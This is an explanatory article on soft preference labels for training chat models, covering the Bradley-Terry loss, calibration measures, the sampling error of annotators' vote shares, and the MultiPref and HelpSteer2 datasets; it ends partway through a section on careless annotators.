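# Soft preference labels: annotator vote shares, stated confidence and AI judges' probabilities

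## What is a soft preference label, and what does it replace?

Developers of chat models collect comparisons to teach the models which answers people like. A person reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one, and training then makes responses like the chosen one more probable. The choice is usually recorded as a hard label, a training target of 1 if the first response won and 0 if the second did. A soft label replaces this with a target anywhere between 0 and 1, which represents the probability of preferring the first response. A soft label of 0.7 can come from the votes of several annotators, from one annotator's stated confidence, or from the probabilities an AI judge assigns to its possible verdicts. The training arithmetic is the same in all three cases, although the label measures something different in each.

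### From a comparison to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes a real comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the responses of many models. The prompt asked who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL gave only a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a current source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The training record keeps only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. It omits whether the person cared about accuracy or the note of caution, how strong the preference was, and whether another person would have agreed.

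Developers train a reward model on many such triples. It is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the reward, for a prompt and a response. Training adjusts the model until chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. In a second stage, reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the responses so that they receive higher rewards, with a penalty if the model drifts too far from its starting point. The two stages together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

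Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the reward can be expressed in terms of the language model itself. A response's reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the same kind of loss that trains a reward model can train the language model directly.

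### What a target of 0.7 demands

Both routes need a rule that connects rewards, which can be any number, with choices. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For responses A and B to the same prompt it assumes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, called the reward gap. Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every reward therefore doesn't change the probability.

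Write q for the probability that the model predicts for A, and p for the target in the data. The standard loss is the cross-entropy:

L = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

With a hard label, one of the two terms is zero. If A won, p is 1 and the loss is −ln q, the form most papers print. With a soft label, both terms remain and push q in opposite directions. The derivative of the loss with respect to the reward gap is q − p, so a training step widens the gap when the model's probability q is below the target p and narrows it when q is above p. The derivative is zero at q = p, and this is the only minimum because the second derivative, q(1 − q), is positive everywhere. For a target of 0.7, the loss is 0.693 at a prediction of 0.5, 0.765 at 0.9, and 0.611 at 0.7, its minimum.

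Inverting the Bradley-Terry formula turns any target into the reward gap at which training comes to rest, ln(p / (1 − p)):

| Target p | Reward gap at the minimum |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 1 (hard label) | no finite value |

The gap does not change evenly with the target. Moving the target from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.85 to the gap, while moving it from 0.95 to 0.99, a change one fifth as large, adds 1.65. An error of a given size in a label therefore shifts the gap most near the ends of the range. For a hard label, no finite gap minimizes the loss, because the loss keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the gap grows.

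Hard labels can still hold graded information. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so if ten people vote on a pair and seven choose A, storing the votes as ten hard labels gives the same average loss as one soft label of 0.7. Even a single vote per pair is an unbiased, though very noisy, sample of the underlying probability, and a model that sees many similar pairs can average out the noise. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, note that the fitted probabilities converge to the true ones as the data grow, provided that the true preferences obey the Bradley-Terry model. More information is lost when a developer collects ten votes and keeps only the majority verdict. A seven-to-three split then becomes the same target as a unanimous vote, and more data of that kind cannot recover the difference.

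With few votes per pair, the averaging can also fail. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer A. Three annotators will all choose A about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and the data then contain a unanimous preference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues analyze such a case in DPO. The best-fitting reward gap is infinite, and the best-fitting language model gives the rejected response a probability of zero, however heavy the penalty for drifting from the starting model. They observe that separate reward models suffer less because in practice regularization keeps their rewards finite. Lambert reports that developers most often train reward models for only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. Hard labels therefore push the reward gap toward infinity, but few real training runs get anywhere near that extreme, and how large the gap becomes depends on settings that have little to do with people's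 preferences.

### A short history of the graded target

Soft labels have been part of the modern method since *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. For each pair, a person could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them. The researchers discarded the pairs that people declined to compare and stored every other judgment as a probability distribution over the two clips, with a probability of 1 on the preferred clip or one half on each for a tie. They used the cross-entropy loss above and assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018)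 kept the three possible labels and the loss. The loss could take any target between 0 and 1, but the only soft value used in either paper was the one half for ties.

*Constitutional AI* (2022) used labels that could take any value between 0 and 1. For judgments of harmlessness, it replaced human annotators with a language model and used the probabilities the model gave to the two answer options as training targets. There were 182,831 labels, one for each prompt, far too many to have ten people judge each one.

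DPO followed in May 2023, but according to *Lecture 6* of Lambert's course on the subject, it took people until about the autumn to find the data and settings that made it work. Variants that accept soft labels came soon after. Conservative DPO puts the soft label into the DPO loss as the target, so training settles when the model's probability matches the label. Geometric DPO, from *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), instead shrinks the training step as the label approaches one half. The 2024 paper also explicitly defined the soft label as an estimate of the true preference probability and listed two ways to get one: votes among people and scoring by an AI model. Its experiments used only AI scoring. Its equations use the same symbol for both, but this doesn't establish that both estimate the true preference probability.

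### One pair, three ways to reach 0.7

In an invented example, a prompt asks for help with a letter to a landlord about broken heating. Response A is short and firm, while Response B is longer and friendlier and cites a tenancy rule.

Ten annotators read both letters and seven choose A, so the vote share is 0.7. It estimates the population preference probability, which is the chance that a person drawn at random from some stated population would choose A. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define human preference this way, with the randomness coming from which person is asked. Each of the ten annotators may be certain of their choice. The three who chose B like a friendly letter, and giving them more time or more facts might not change the share.

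Now suppose a single annotator chooses A and says she is only 70 percent sure because she does not know whether the rule in B exists. Her stated confidence is also 0.7, but here the number reflects a gap in her knowledge, and it would probably move towards 0 or 1 if she looked the rule up. Confidence also differs from preference strength, which is how much better she finds A. She could be nearly certain that A is slightly better.

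The third route needs no annotator. A developer shows the pair to a language model, asks which response is better, and reads off the probabilities of the next piece of text. If "(A)" gets 0.42 and "(B)" gets 0.18, with the remainder spread over other continuations, normalizing over the two options gives a judge probability of 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.7 for (A). This number directly describes only how one model continues one piece of text. The developer would have to measure whether it also tracks disagreement among people, or the chance that the verdict is right.

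The three numbers can differ for the same pair. If ten annotators are each 70 percent sure that A is better, all ten may well choose it. In that case, the average stated confidence is 0.7 but the vote share is 1. Training a reward model on 0.7 pushes the gap between the two responses' rewards toward 0.85, whereas training on 1 keeps increasing the gap without limit.

### How to tell whether a probability is any good

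A source of probabilities is calibrated if an event happens in a fraction p of the cases to which the source gives probability p. Here, the event is that a new annotator chooses A. Suppose an AI judge gives A a probability of 0.7 in each of 100 pairs. The judge is calibrated at that level if new annotators choose A in 70 of the pairs, and overconfident if they choose A in only 55.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes this over the whole range of predictions. The predictions are sorted into bins, and ECE is the average absolute difference between a bin's mean stated probability and its observed frequency, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Suppose the observed frequency is 0.55 for the hundred pairs predicted at 0.7, and 0.95 for another hundred predicted at 0.9. The differences are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.10. If all two hundred pairs are put in one bin, the average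 prediction is 0.80 and the observed frequency is 0.75, so the ECE is only 0.05. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) warns that ECE depends on the choice of bins.

A worse weakness of ECE is that a predictor can score a perfect zero by returning the dataset's average for every case, as *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a study of reward models that grade steps of reasoning, describes. This is especially easy with preference data. Which response counts as the first is arbitrary, so *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, sensibly computes ECE with every pair in both orders. The average is then exactly one half, and a reward model that gives every response the same score has an ECE of zero. A low ECE therefore means little without some evidence that the predictions also distinguish between pairs.

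The Brier score is harder to game. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. A prediction of 0.7 that A wins scores 0.09 if A wins and 0.49 if B wins. If A wins 70 percent of the time, predicting 0.7 averages 0.21, while predicting 0.5 or 0.9 averages 0.25. The best attainable average here is 0.21 rather than zero because even a perfectly calibrated predictor can't be certain how any single choice will turn out.

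A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when one reports the true probability. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well language models judge their own certainty, uses the Brier score because it has this property, so a model gains no advantage by exaggerating or hedging. The absolute difference between prediction and outcome lacks this property and rewards overclaiming. If the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average error of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives 0.30.

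The log score, −ln of the probability given to what happened, is also proper, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) notes in comparing it with the Brier score. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A prediction of 0.999 that turns out wrong scores 6.9, whereas the Brier score can never exceed 1. Cross-entropy is the log score averaged over the target distribution, so its minimum is exactly at q = p. This guarantees only that the best prediction matches the target, not that the target is right, so a model trained on labels of 0.7 does best by predicting 0.7 even if 95 people in a hundred would have chosen A.

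## Against what should a preference probability be calibrated?

Checking whether a preference probability is calibrated requires specifying the event it refers to. "A is better with probability 0.7" could refer to another annotator's vote, the same annotator's next answer, or a verdict under a rulebook, and a number that is accurate for one may be badly off for another.

### Three events behind one number

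The 0.7 may be a population preference probability. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets this probability as the target for AI judges. Testing a number against that target requires new votes from people who did not help produce the number.

The 0.7 may instead be the probability that one annotator would choose A again next week, or would still choose it after reflection. Even repeating a choice is far from certain. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chat models should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated earlier comparisons after three days with their old choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons. People who picked their usual favourite 80 percent of the time, independently on each occasion, would also agree with themselves 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The sample was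 small, and the scale had an "about the same" option that complicates the calculation. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports related instability in PRISM, where annotators sometimes gave scores at least 15 points apart to similar prompts and responses. That is weaker evidence than a retest, because the responses were similar rather than identical.

Finally, the probability may be that A is the right answer under a written standard, such as a guideline that puts factual accuracy above tone. Votes then matter only as evidence of what the standard implies, and the probability should be calibrated against the judgments of someone who applies the standard carefully.

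Suppose 70 percent of people prefer A in each of 100 pairs. One AI judge gives A a probability of 0.7 in every pair, and another gives it 1.0. Annotators who chose A choose it again 80 percent of the time, and A is right under the standard in 90 of the pairs.

| Event | How often it happens | Gap for the judge at 0.7 | Gap for the judge at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh individual vote goes to A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
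| The majority label of a large panel is A | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 |
| An annotator who chose A chooses it again | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A is right under the written standard | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Each judge is perfectly calibrated against one kind of label and off by 30 percentage points against the other. Under a proper scoring rule, which judge does better still depends on the label. The judge at 0.7 has the lower Brier score against fresh votes (0.21 versus 0.30), while the judge at 1.0 has the lower score against majority labels (0 versus 0.09).

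The majority label is an odd event to calibrate against, because it describes a panel rather than a person or a standard, and it changes with the size of the panel. A wins the majority in about 78 percent of the pairs with three annotators per pair, and in about 84 percent with five. Hiring more annotators therefore changes the measured calibration of both judges, even though neither the judges nor people's tastes have changed.

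### The case against majority labels

Most calibration studies have nonetheless used majority labels. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argued in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that this is a mistake wherever people really differ.

1. People's labels for an item are draws from a distribution, and on many tasks that distribution does not put all its weight on one label.
2. A classifier that returned exactly this distribution for every item should count as perfectly calibrated.
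3. The usual ECE counts a prediction as correct when the classifier's most probable label is the majority label. The ideal classifier always meets that test, so its accuracy is 1.
4. Its average confidence is below 1, because people disagree.
5. ECE therefore reports an error for the ideal classifier, and the only way to remove the error is to make its probabilities less faithful to people's judgments.

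They checked the conclusion on ChaosNLI, which holds 100 people's judgments on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. An "oracle" that returned the vote shares had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary trained classifier. The dataset's makers had picked items on which at most three of five earlier annotators agreed, so the oracle's error would be smaller on less contentious data.

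The researchers then applied temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one constant to make its probabilities more or less extreme. RoBERTa's ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The adjustment reduced both the number of badly wrong predictions and the number of nearly exact ones.

In place of ECE, Baan and colleagues proposed three comparisons with the whole distribution of votes: its entropy (how evenly the votes spread), the ranking of the labels, and the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. With only two responses, the first two lose most of their value. Entropy is the same for 0.7 and 0.3, so it doesn't show which response people prefer, and the ranking shows only which response leads. The distance becomes the absolute difference between the predicted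 probability and the vote share, which is useful with 100 votes per item. With a single vote, it is the absolute error, which rewards overstated confidence.

The argument depends on premise 2, which is open to challenge. It is sensible to ask how often a classifier's top answer will match the majority, and the ordinary ECE addresses that question. In a later position paper, *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) accept that both the chance of a model's error and the variation among people are worth knowing, but they object to using one distribution for both. If a model spreads its probability evenly, a reader can't tell whether every answer is plausible or the prediction is worthless. They would reserve the model's probabilities for variation among people and train a separate component to predict errors.

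*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) keeps ECE but draws each test label at random from the annotators' votes, so a 70/30 item gets the minority label 30 percent of the time. In a toy dataset with one 70/30 cluster, temperature scaling fitted to majority labels cut the error against majority labels from 3.25 to 1.11 percent but raised the error against drawn labels from 6.26 to 9.64 percent. On ChaosNLI, a RoBERTa model adjusted by a single constant fitted to majority labels still had an error of 10.55 percent against drawn labels. The error was 3.22 percent when the constant was fitted to the full vote distributions and 2.82 percent when it was fitted to one randomly drawn vote per item. So one vote per item can be enough for calibrating against the population, as it can for training.

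Later work has extended the comparison with whole distributions. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) scores models that rate the severity of cyberbullying by their distance from the annotators' distribution. A 12-parameter correction fitted to those distributions brought a model trained on majority labels within about 5 percent of one trained on the distributions. In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) use the distance to decide when a classifier should abstain. A second model estimates how the crowd would vote, and the classifier withholds its answer when its probabilities are too far from that estimate.

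### Right on average, wrong on every pair

Drawing labels from individual votes defines the event being predicted, but a constant prediction can still reach an ECE of zero. Suppose that 90 percent of people prefer A in half of the pairs and 50 percent do in the other half. A judge that always reports the overall rate, 0.7, has an ECE of zero against fresh votes, yet it is off by 0.2 on every pair. As a training target, 0.7 corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85 on every pair, whereas the true splits imply a gap of 2.20 on the clear pairs and none on the contested ones.

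The constant judge has an average Brier score of 0.21, while a judge that reported each pair's true split would average 0.17. Statisticians call the excess of 0.04 the grouping loss, because it comes from giving unlike cases the same probability. Grouping loss can occur even when accuracy is good. *Beyond calibration* (2022) constructs a classifier that is calibrated and always favours the more likely answer, but still gives the wrong probability in every case.

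Calibration within groups, such as coding questions or requests for poems, falls between calibration on average and calibration for each single pair. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) describes average calibration as fairly easy to achieve and group calibration as a partial remedy, since the groups must be specified or computable from the inputs. There is no neutral way to choose the groups. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) connects this choice to the reference class problem, the question of which set of similar cases should determine the probability of a single case.

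A judge that matches the split on each pair is calibrated, as Li and colleagues point out, but a calibrated judge need not match the split on each pair. In their experiments with Gemma-2-9B, for example, temperature scaling gave a slightly lower ECE than training with a Brier-score reward (0.083 against 0.088) but a larger mean squared distance from the vote share on each pair (0.084 against 0.076). With Qwen-2.5-7B, Brier training did better on both measures. The "votes" came from another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas, so the figures illustrate the measures but don't establish agreement with people.

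Checking a match on each pair would seem to require many votes per pair, but comparing two judges takes less. If the true split is p and a judge reports q, the expected Brier score against one fresh vote is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term, p(1 − p), is the same for every judge, so one fresh vote on each of many pairs can show which of two judges is closer to the true splits. It can't show how close either one is, because p(1 − p) is unknown without more votes on the same pair.

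### What more evidence would remove

A judge may report 0.5 for a pair for different reasons. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) gives the example of a coin forecast of 50 percent heads, which may come from knowing that the coin is fair or from not knowing which of two coins with opposite biases is being tossed. Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more evidence would remove it and aleatoric if it would not. For preferences, the epistemic part is not knowing how people would split, and the aleatoric part is the split itself.

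Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tried to measure epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. An AI judge read descriptions of 500 simulated three-sided dice and predicted how they would land, and a small statistical model combined its predictions with up to ten observed rolls per die. As rolls accumulated, the epistemic estimate fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the aleatoric estimate stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true value of 0.892. Separating the two can help a developer choose which pairs to send to experts, because an expert's label is wasted on a pair whose split the developer already knows. On ChaosNLI, sending experts the items with the most epistemic uncertainty removed 83 percent more error than sending those with the most total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well.

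Whether uncertainty can be removed also depends on what counts as evidence. With more votes on the landlord letters, we could estimate the share of people who prefer A more precisely, but the voters still wouldn't know whether the tenancy rule exists. A note establishing whether it does might change their votes, and so change a split that had looked irreducible.

Part of the spread in votes may also come from people who disagree with themselves. A vote share of 0.7 could come from a population in which 70 percent always choose A and 30 percent always choose B, or from one in which everybody chooses A seven times out of ten. In a retest, everyone in the first population would repeat their choice, but only 58 percent of the second would. Lail notes that one label per annotator and item cannot separate these cases. Repeated questions can, and *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of which actions people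 want from robots, uses them to give less weight to participants who answer inconsistently. The distinction is irrelevant for predicting the next vote, but it matters a great deal to a developer who wants to know whether people hold different preferences or weak ones.

### Noise, or the thing to be learned

If there is one right answer and annotators miss it through haste or factual error, their votes are noisy measurements and the vote share is the wrong number to train on. Suppose each of ten independent annotators is right 70 percent of the time, and the two responses are equally likely to be right before any votes are counted. A seven-to-three vote for response A then gives odds of (0.7/0.3)⁴ to 1 that A is right, or a probability of about 97 percent, so a soft label of 0.7 would be far too low.

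Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*. As a crowd grows, the vote share converges to the annotators' average accuracy, so it is calibrated as a probability of the right answer only if that accuracy approaches 100 percent. Across 39 sets of human labels, they found that vote shares were underconfident, with an average ECE of 12 percent. The proof assumes that annotators' errors are independent given the right answer, which is false when many annotators share a misconception. Some of the datasets also concern sentiment and toxicity, where people dispute whether a single right label exists.

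Questions of taste and values are different, because someone who prefers a friendly letter hasn't made an error that a larger panel would correct. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, hold that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their labels is the correct target rather than a noisy estimate of one. Their experiments can't prove this. Classifiers trained on vote distributions ended up closer to those distributions than classifiers trained on majority labels, but that is an improvement only if the distribution is the right target. The argument also depends on which disagreements count as legitimate. Judging that requires knowing why people disagreed, which vote counts alone don't show.

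The answer depends partly on the instructions given to annotators. Baan and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, recall a distinction between prescriptive labelling, which asks annotators to apply one consistent view, and descriptive labelling, which invites them to give their own. Disagreement under prescriptive instructions signals a mistake or an unclear rule, while under descriptive instructions it is part of the information being collected. Preference data often mixes the two, since an instruction to choose the "better" response covers both accuracy and charm. If the three people who chose the longer letter to the landlord did so because they believed in a rule that does not exist, their votes are errors about accuracy, but if they liked its tone, their votes reflect their taste. A developer could find out which by asking for their reasons, or by telling new annotators whether the rule exists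 and counting their votes.

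## How well does the share of annotators' votes estimate a preference probability?

Counting votes is the most direct way to estimate a population preference probability. If a developer draws m annotators at random from the stated population, each votes independently, and a fraction p of the population prefers A, then the number of votes for A follows a binomial distribution with mean mp. The vote share is therefore an unbiased estimate of p, meaning that its average over many such draws equals p. But a dataset contains only one such draw of annotators per pair, and real annotators are rarely a random sample.

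### What a handful of votes can show

The standard error of the vote share, its typical distance from p, is √(p(1 − p)/m). If 70 percent of people prefer A, the standard error is 0.23 with four votes, 0.14 with ten and 0.05 with a hundred. Halving the standard error takes four times as many votes.

With four votes and p = 0.7, the possible results are:

| Votes for A | Probability | Vote share | Reward gap at the minimum | Smoothed share |
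|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | 1 | no finite value | 0.83 |
| 3 | 41% | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 26% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.25 | −1.10 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1% | 0 | no finite value | 0.17 |

The correct reward gap is 0.85, but no possible vote split produces it. About a quarter of the time, all the annotators vote for A, so the soft label is the same as a hard label. Another quarter of the time, the vote is tied, so training pushes the two rewards toward the same value.

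The last column uses a standard correction, which assumes that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any votes come in (a uniform prior). After k of m annotators choose A, the probability of each value of p is proportional to p^k (1 − p)^(m − k), and the mean of p is (k + 1)/(m + 2). Four votes out of four become 5/6, with a reward gap of 1.61. The correction is equivalent to adding one invented vote for each response.

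Smoothing biases the estimate but makes it more stable. With p = 0.7 and four votes, the smoothed share averages 0.63 rather than 0.7, but its mean squared error is 0.028, about half the raw share's 0.053. With four votes, the smoothed share's mean squared error is 1/36 for every p, and the raw share's is lower only when p is below about 0.13 or above about 0.87. Smoothing therefore improves estimates for contested pairs but worsens them where nearly everyone agrees. If most of a developer's pairs have a clear favourite, a prior fitted to the splits in the data is a better choice than the uniform prior.

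Khurana and colleagues, who had between one and five votes per item in their hate-speech data, used a different formula. They applied the softmax function to the vote counts, which exponentiates each count and then normalizes. A 4-to-0 vote becomes 0.98 instead of 1, so its log-odds are finite. But a 3-to-1 vote becomes 0.88, which is more extreme than the actual share of 0.75, and a 70-to-30 vote becomes indistinguishable from 1. The result depends on how many people voted as well as how they split, so it does not estimate p.

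### Separate votes and soft labels

The match between ten separate hard labels and one soft label of 0.7, noted earlier, holds for any number of votes. Write vⱼ = 1 if annotator j chose A and 0 otherwise, s for the vote share, and q for the model's probability for A. The total cross-entropy over the m separate votes is

Σ [−vⱼ ln q − (1 − vⱼ) ln(1 − q)] = m [−s ln q − (1 − s) ln(1 − q)],

because the vⱼ add up to ms. The right-hand side is the loss for one soft label s, multiplied by m. The two sides are equal for every q, so their gradients are equal too.

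Training on every vote is therefore equivalent to training on the vote share, with each pair weighted by its number of votes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared reward models trained on majority labels with models trained on each annotator's label as a separate example. Apart from the treatment of ties, they were comparing hard labels with soft ones.

The weight matters when some pairs have more votes than others. Training on separate votes gives a pair with five votes five-thirds as much influence as a pair with three, whereas using one unweighted soft label per pair gives them equal influence. If the votes are independent, the extra influence is justified because five votes contain more information. But if a developer calls in extra annotators only when the first few disagree, disputed pairs will get more weight in the training data. Separate votes and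 weighted soft labels are also equivalent only in their loss over the whole dataset. In small training batches, the separate votes on one pair are used at different steps, which makes the individual steps noisier.

### Measuring a model against a noisy share

Vote shares also serve as test data, and there the sampling error makes every model look worse than it is. The earlier formula for one fresh vote extends to the share s among m of them, for which the expected squared error of a prediction q is

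E[(q − s)²] = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/m.

The formula follows from writing q − s as (q − p) + (p − s) and squaring it. The cross term, 2(q − p)(p − s), averages to zero because s averages to p and q does not depend on the test votes. The two squares remain, and the average of (p − s)² is the binomial variance. The formula does not apply to pairs the model has trained on, because q then depends on their votes.

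Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, prove this for sets of reward models that are meant to split over a pair in the same proportion as people do. Even a set that matched the population exactly would show an average squared error of p(1 − p)/m. As with single votes, this extra term doesn't affect comparisons between models, but it can be much larger than a model's true squared error. On pairs with p = 0.7 and m = 4 votes, the term is 0.0525, so a model with a measured squared error of 0.06 appears to be off by about 0.24 when it is really off by about 0.09.

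With at least two votes per pair, an evaluator can remove the excess by subtracting s(1 − s)/(m − 1) from each squared error. The expected value of this correction is p(1 − p)/m, so the result is an unbiased estimate of (q − p)². With two votes, the correction is 0 when they agree and 0.25 when they differ. The corrected error is very imprecise for any one pair and can even be negative, but the noise averages out over thousands of pairs.

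### Datasets with several votes per pair

Khurana and colleagues note that most language datasets have only three to five annotations per item, and many preference datasets have just one. Zhang and colleagues released the individual annotations for two preference datasets that had been available only in aggregated form. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs. Four annotators picked the better response in each pair or called a tie, and graded how much better their choice was. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the difference between the scores as the preference.

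A pair counts as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39 percent of pairs diverge, and in HelpSteer2, 24 percent do. Each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it in 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement between annotators, measured by a weighted Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

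The gap between 39 and 24 percent doesn't show that MultiPref's prompts are more divisive, because a larger panel has more chances to disagree. On a pair with p = 0.7, four independent votes are split 75 percent of the time and three votes 63 percent. The two figures are also harder to compare because HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response separately instead of choosing between the two.

Other datasets have more votes per pair, but fewer pairs. Most comparisons of summaries in the Reddit TL;DR dataset have a single vote. Halpern and colleagues kept those with at least two, which left 3,217. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how alike language models' answers are, reports 25 annotations on each of 500 response pairs in its Infinity-Chat data, with ten pairs for each of 50 open-ended queries.

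| Dataset | Pairs | Votes per pair | Standard error at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | about 10,000 | 4 | 0.23 |
| HelpSteer2 | about 12,000 | 3 to 5 | 0.20 to 0.26 |
| Reddit TL;DR, multi-vote part | 3,217 | 7.6 on average | about 0.17 |
| Infinity-Chat | 500 | 25 | 0.09 |

In Infinity-Chat, the splits vary widely from pair to pair, and some pairs have almost even support for every answer option. With 25 votes per pair, chance is unlikely to turn an even split into a lopsided one, so the variation must largely reflect real differences in how divided people are. Four votes per pair are enough to establish that a dataset contains disagreement, but too few to identify reliably which pairs people are divided over.

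### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and grouped the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check that they could apply the categories consistently. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
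|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
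| Errors | False, broken or mistaken output | 14% | 24% |

In a typical disagreement over length, annotators compared a 356-word answer with a 53-word answer to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. A prompt asking the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server can be read in several ways. One response described the model as a robust database, while the other printed only a command prompt.

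The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. If so, the vote share reflects real differences in preference. But the evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The samples are small enough that a frequency near 40 percent has a standard error of about five percentage points or more, and the researchers agreed only moderately with one another on the causes of disagreement (a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). Errors in the responses played a part in 14 and 24 percent of the diverging pairs in the two datasets, and some annotators may have missed a mistake in those pairs.

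Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so someone inferring the causes of disagreement from the responses can find a plausible stylistic reason for almost any vote, including one cast without reading them. The taxonomy therefore shows what annotators could reasonably have disagreed about, but it doesn't rule out that some of the disagreement is carelessness.

### Whose share is it?

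The formulas above assume that annotators are a random sample of the population in question. MultiPref's 189 annotators came from the recruitment platform Prolific and labelled about 225 examples each on average. HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 annotators came through the data company Scale AI and were all based in the United States. Annotators for both datasets had to be fluent in English. Halpern and colleagues describe each MultiPref pair as labelled by two crowdworkers and two domain experts, so its vote share estimates the preference probability in an even mix of the two groups.

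Extra votes from an unrepresentative pool reduce the sampling error of the vote share but not its bias. If 70 percent of the population prefers A but only 60 percent of the annotator pool does, the share from m votes has a mean squared error of 0.1² + 0.24/m, where the first term is the squared bias and the second is the sampling variance. Beyond 24 votes, the bias term is larger than the variance term, and with 100 votes it is about four times as large.

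The same people also vote on many pairs. MultiPref has about 40,000 votes, but they come from only 189 people, which is a small sample for estimating a general preference, such as how much people like long answers. If that group happens to like brevity, the bias will recur in thousands of pairs, and a reward model will learn it as a general preference.

Shared instructions and procedures can have a similar effect. MultiPref's annotators judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as well as overall preference. Someone who has just checked two responses for truthfulness may weigh truthfulness more heavily in their overall preference than an ordinary user would. If all annotators follow the same guideline, or all see response A first, adding more annotators won't remove the resulting shift in their votes. The votes may still be independent, but their share estimates the preference of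 people working under those conditions. This is a bias in descriptive labelling, though prescriptive labelling is designed to produce it.

### Annotators who are not paying attention

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model carelessness as a coin flip. An annotator treats a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random, so the expected vote share is

ηp + (1 − η)/2.

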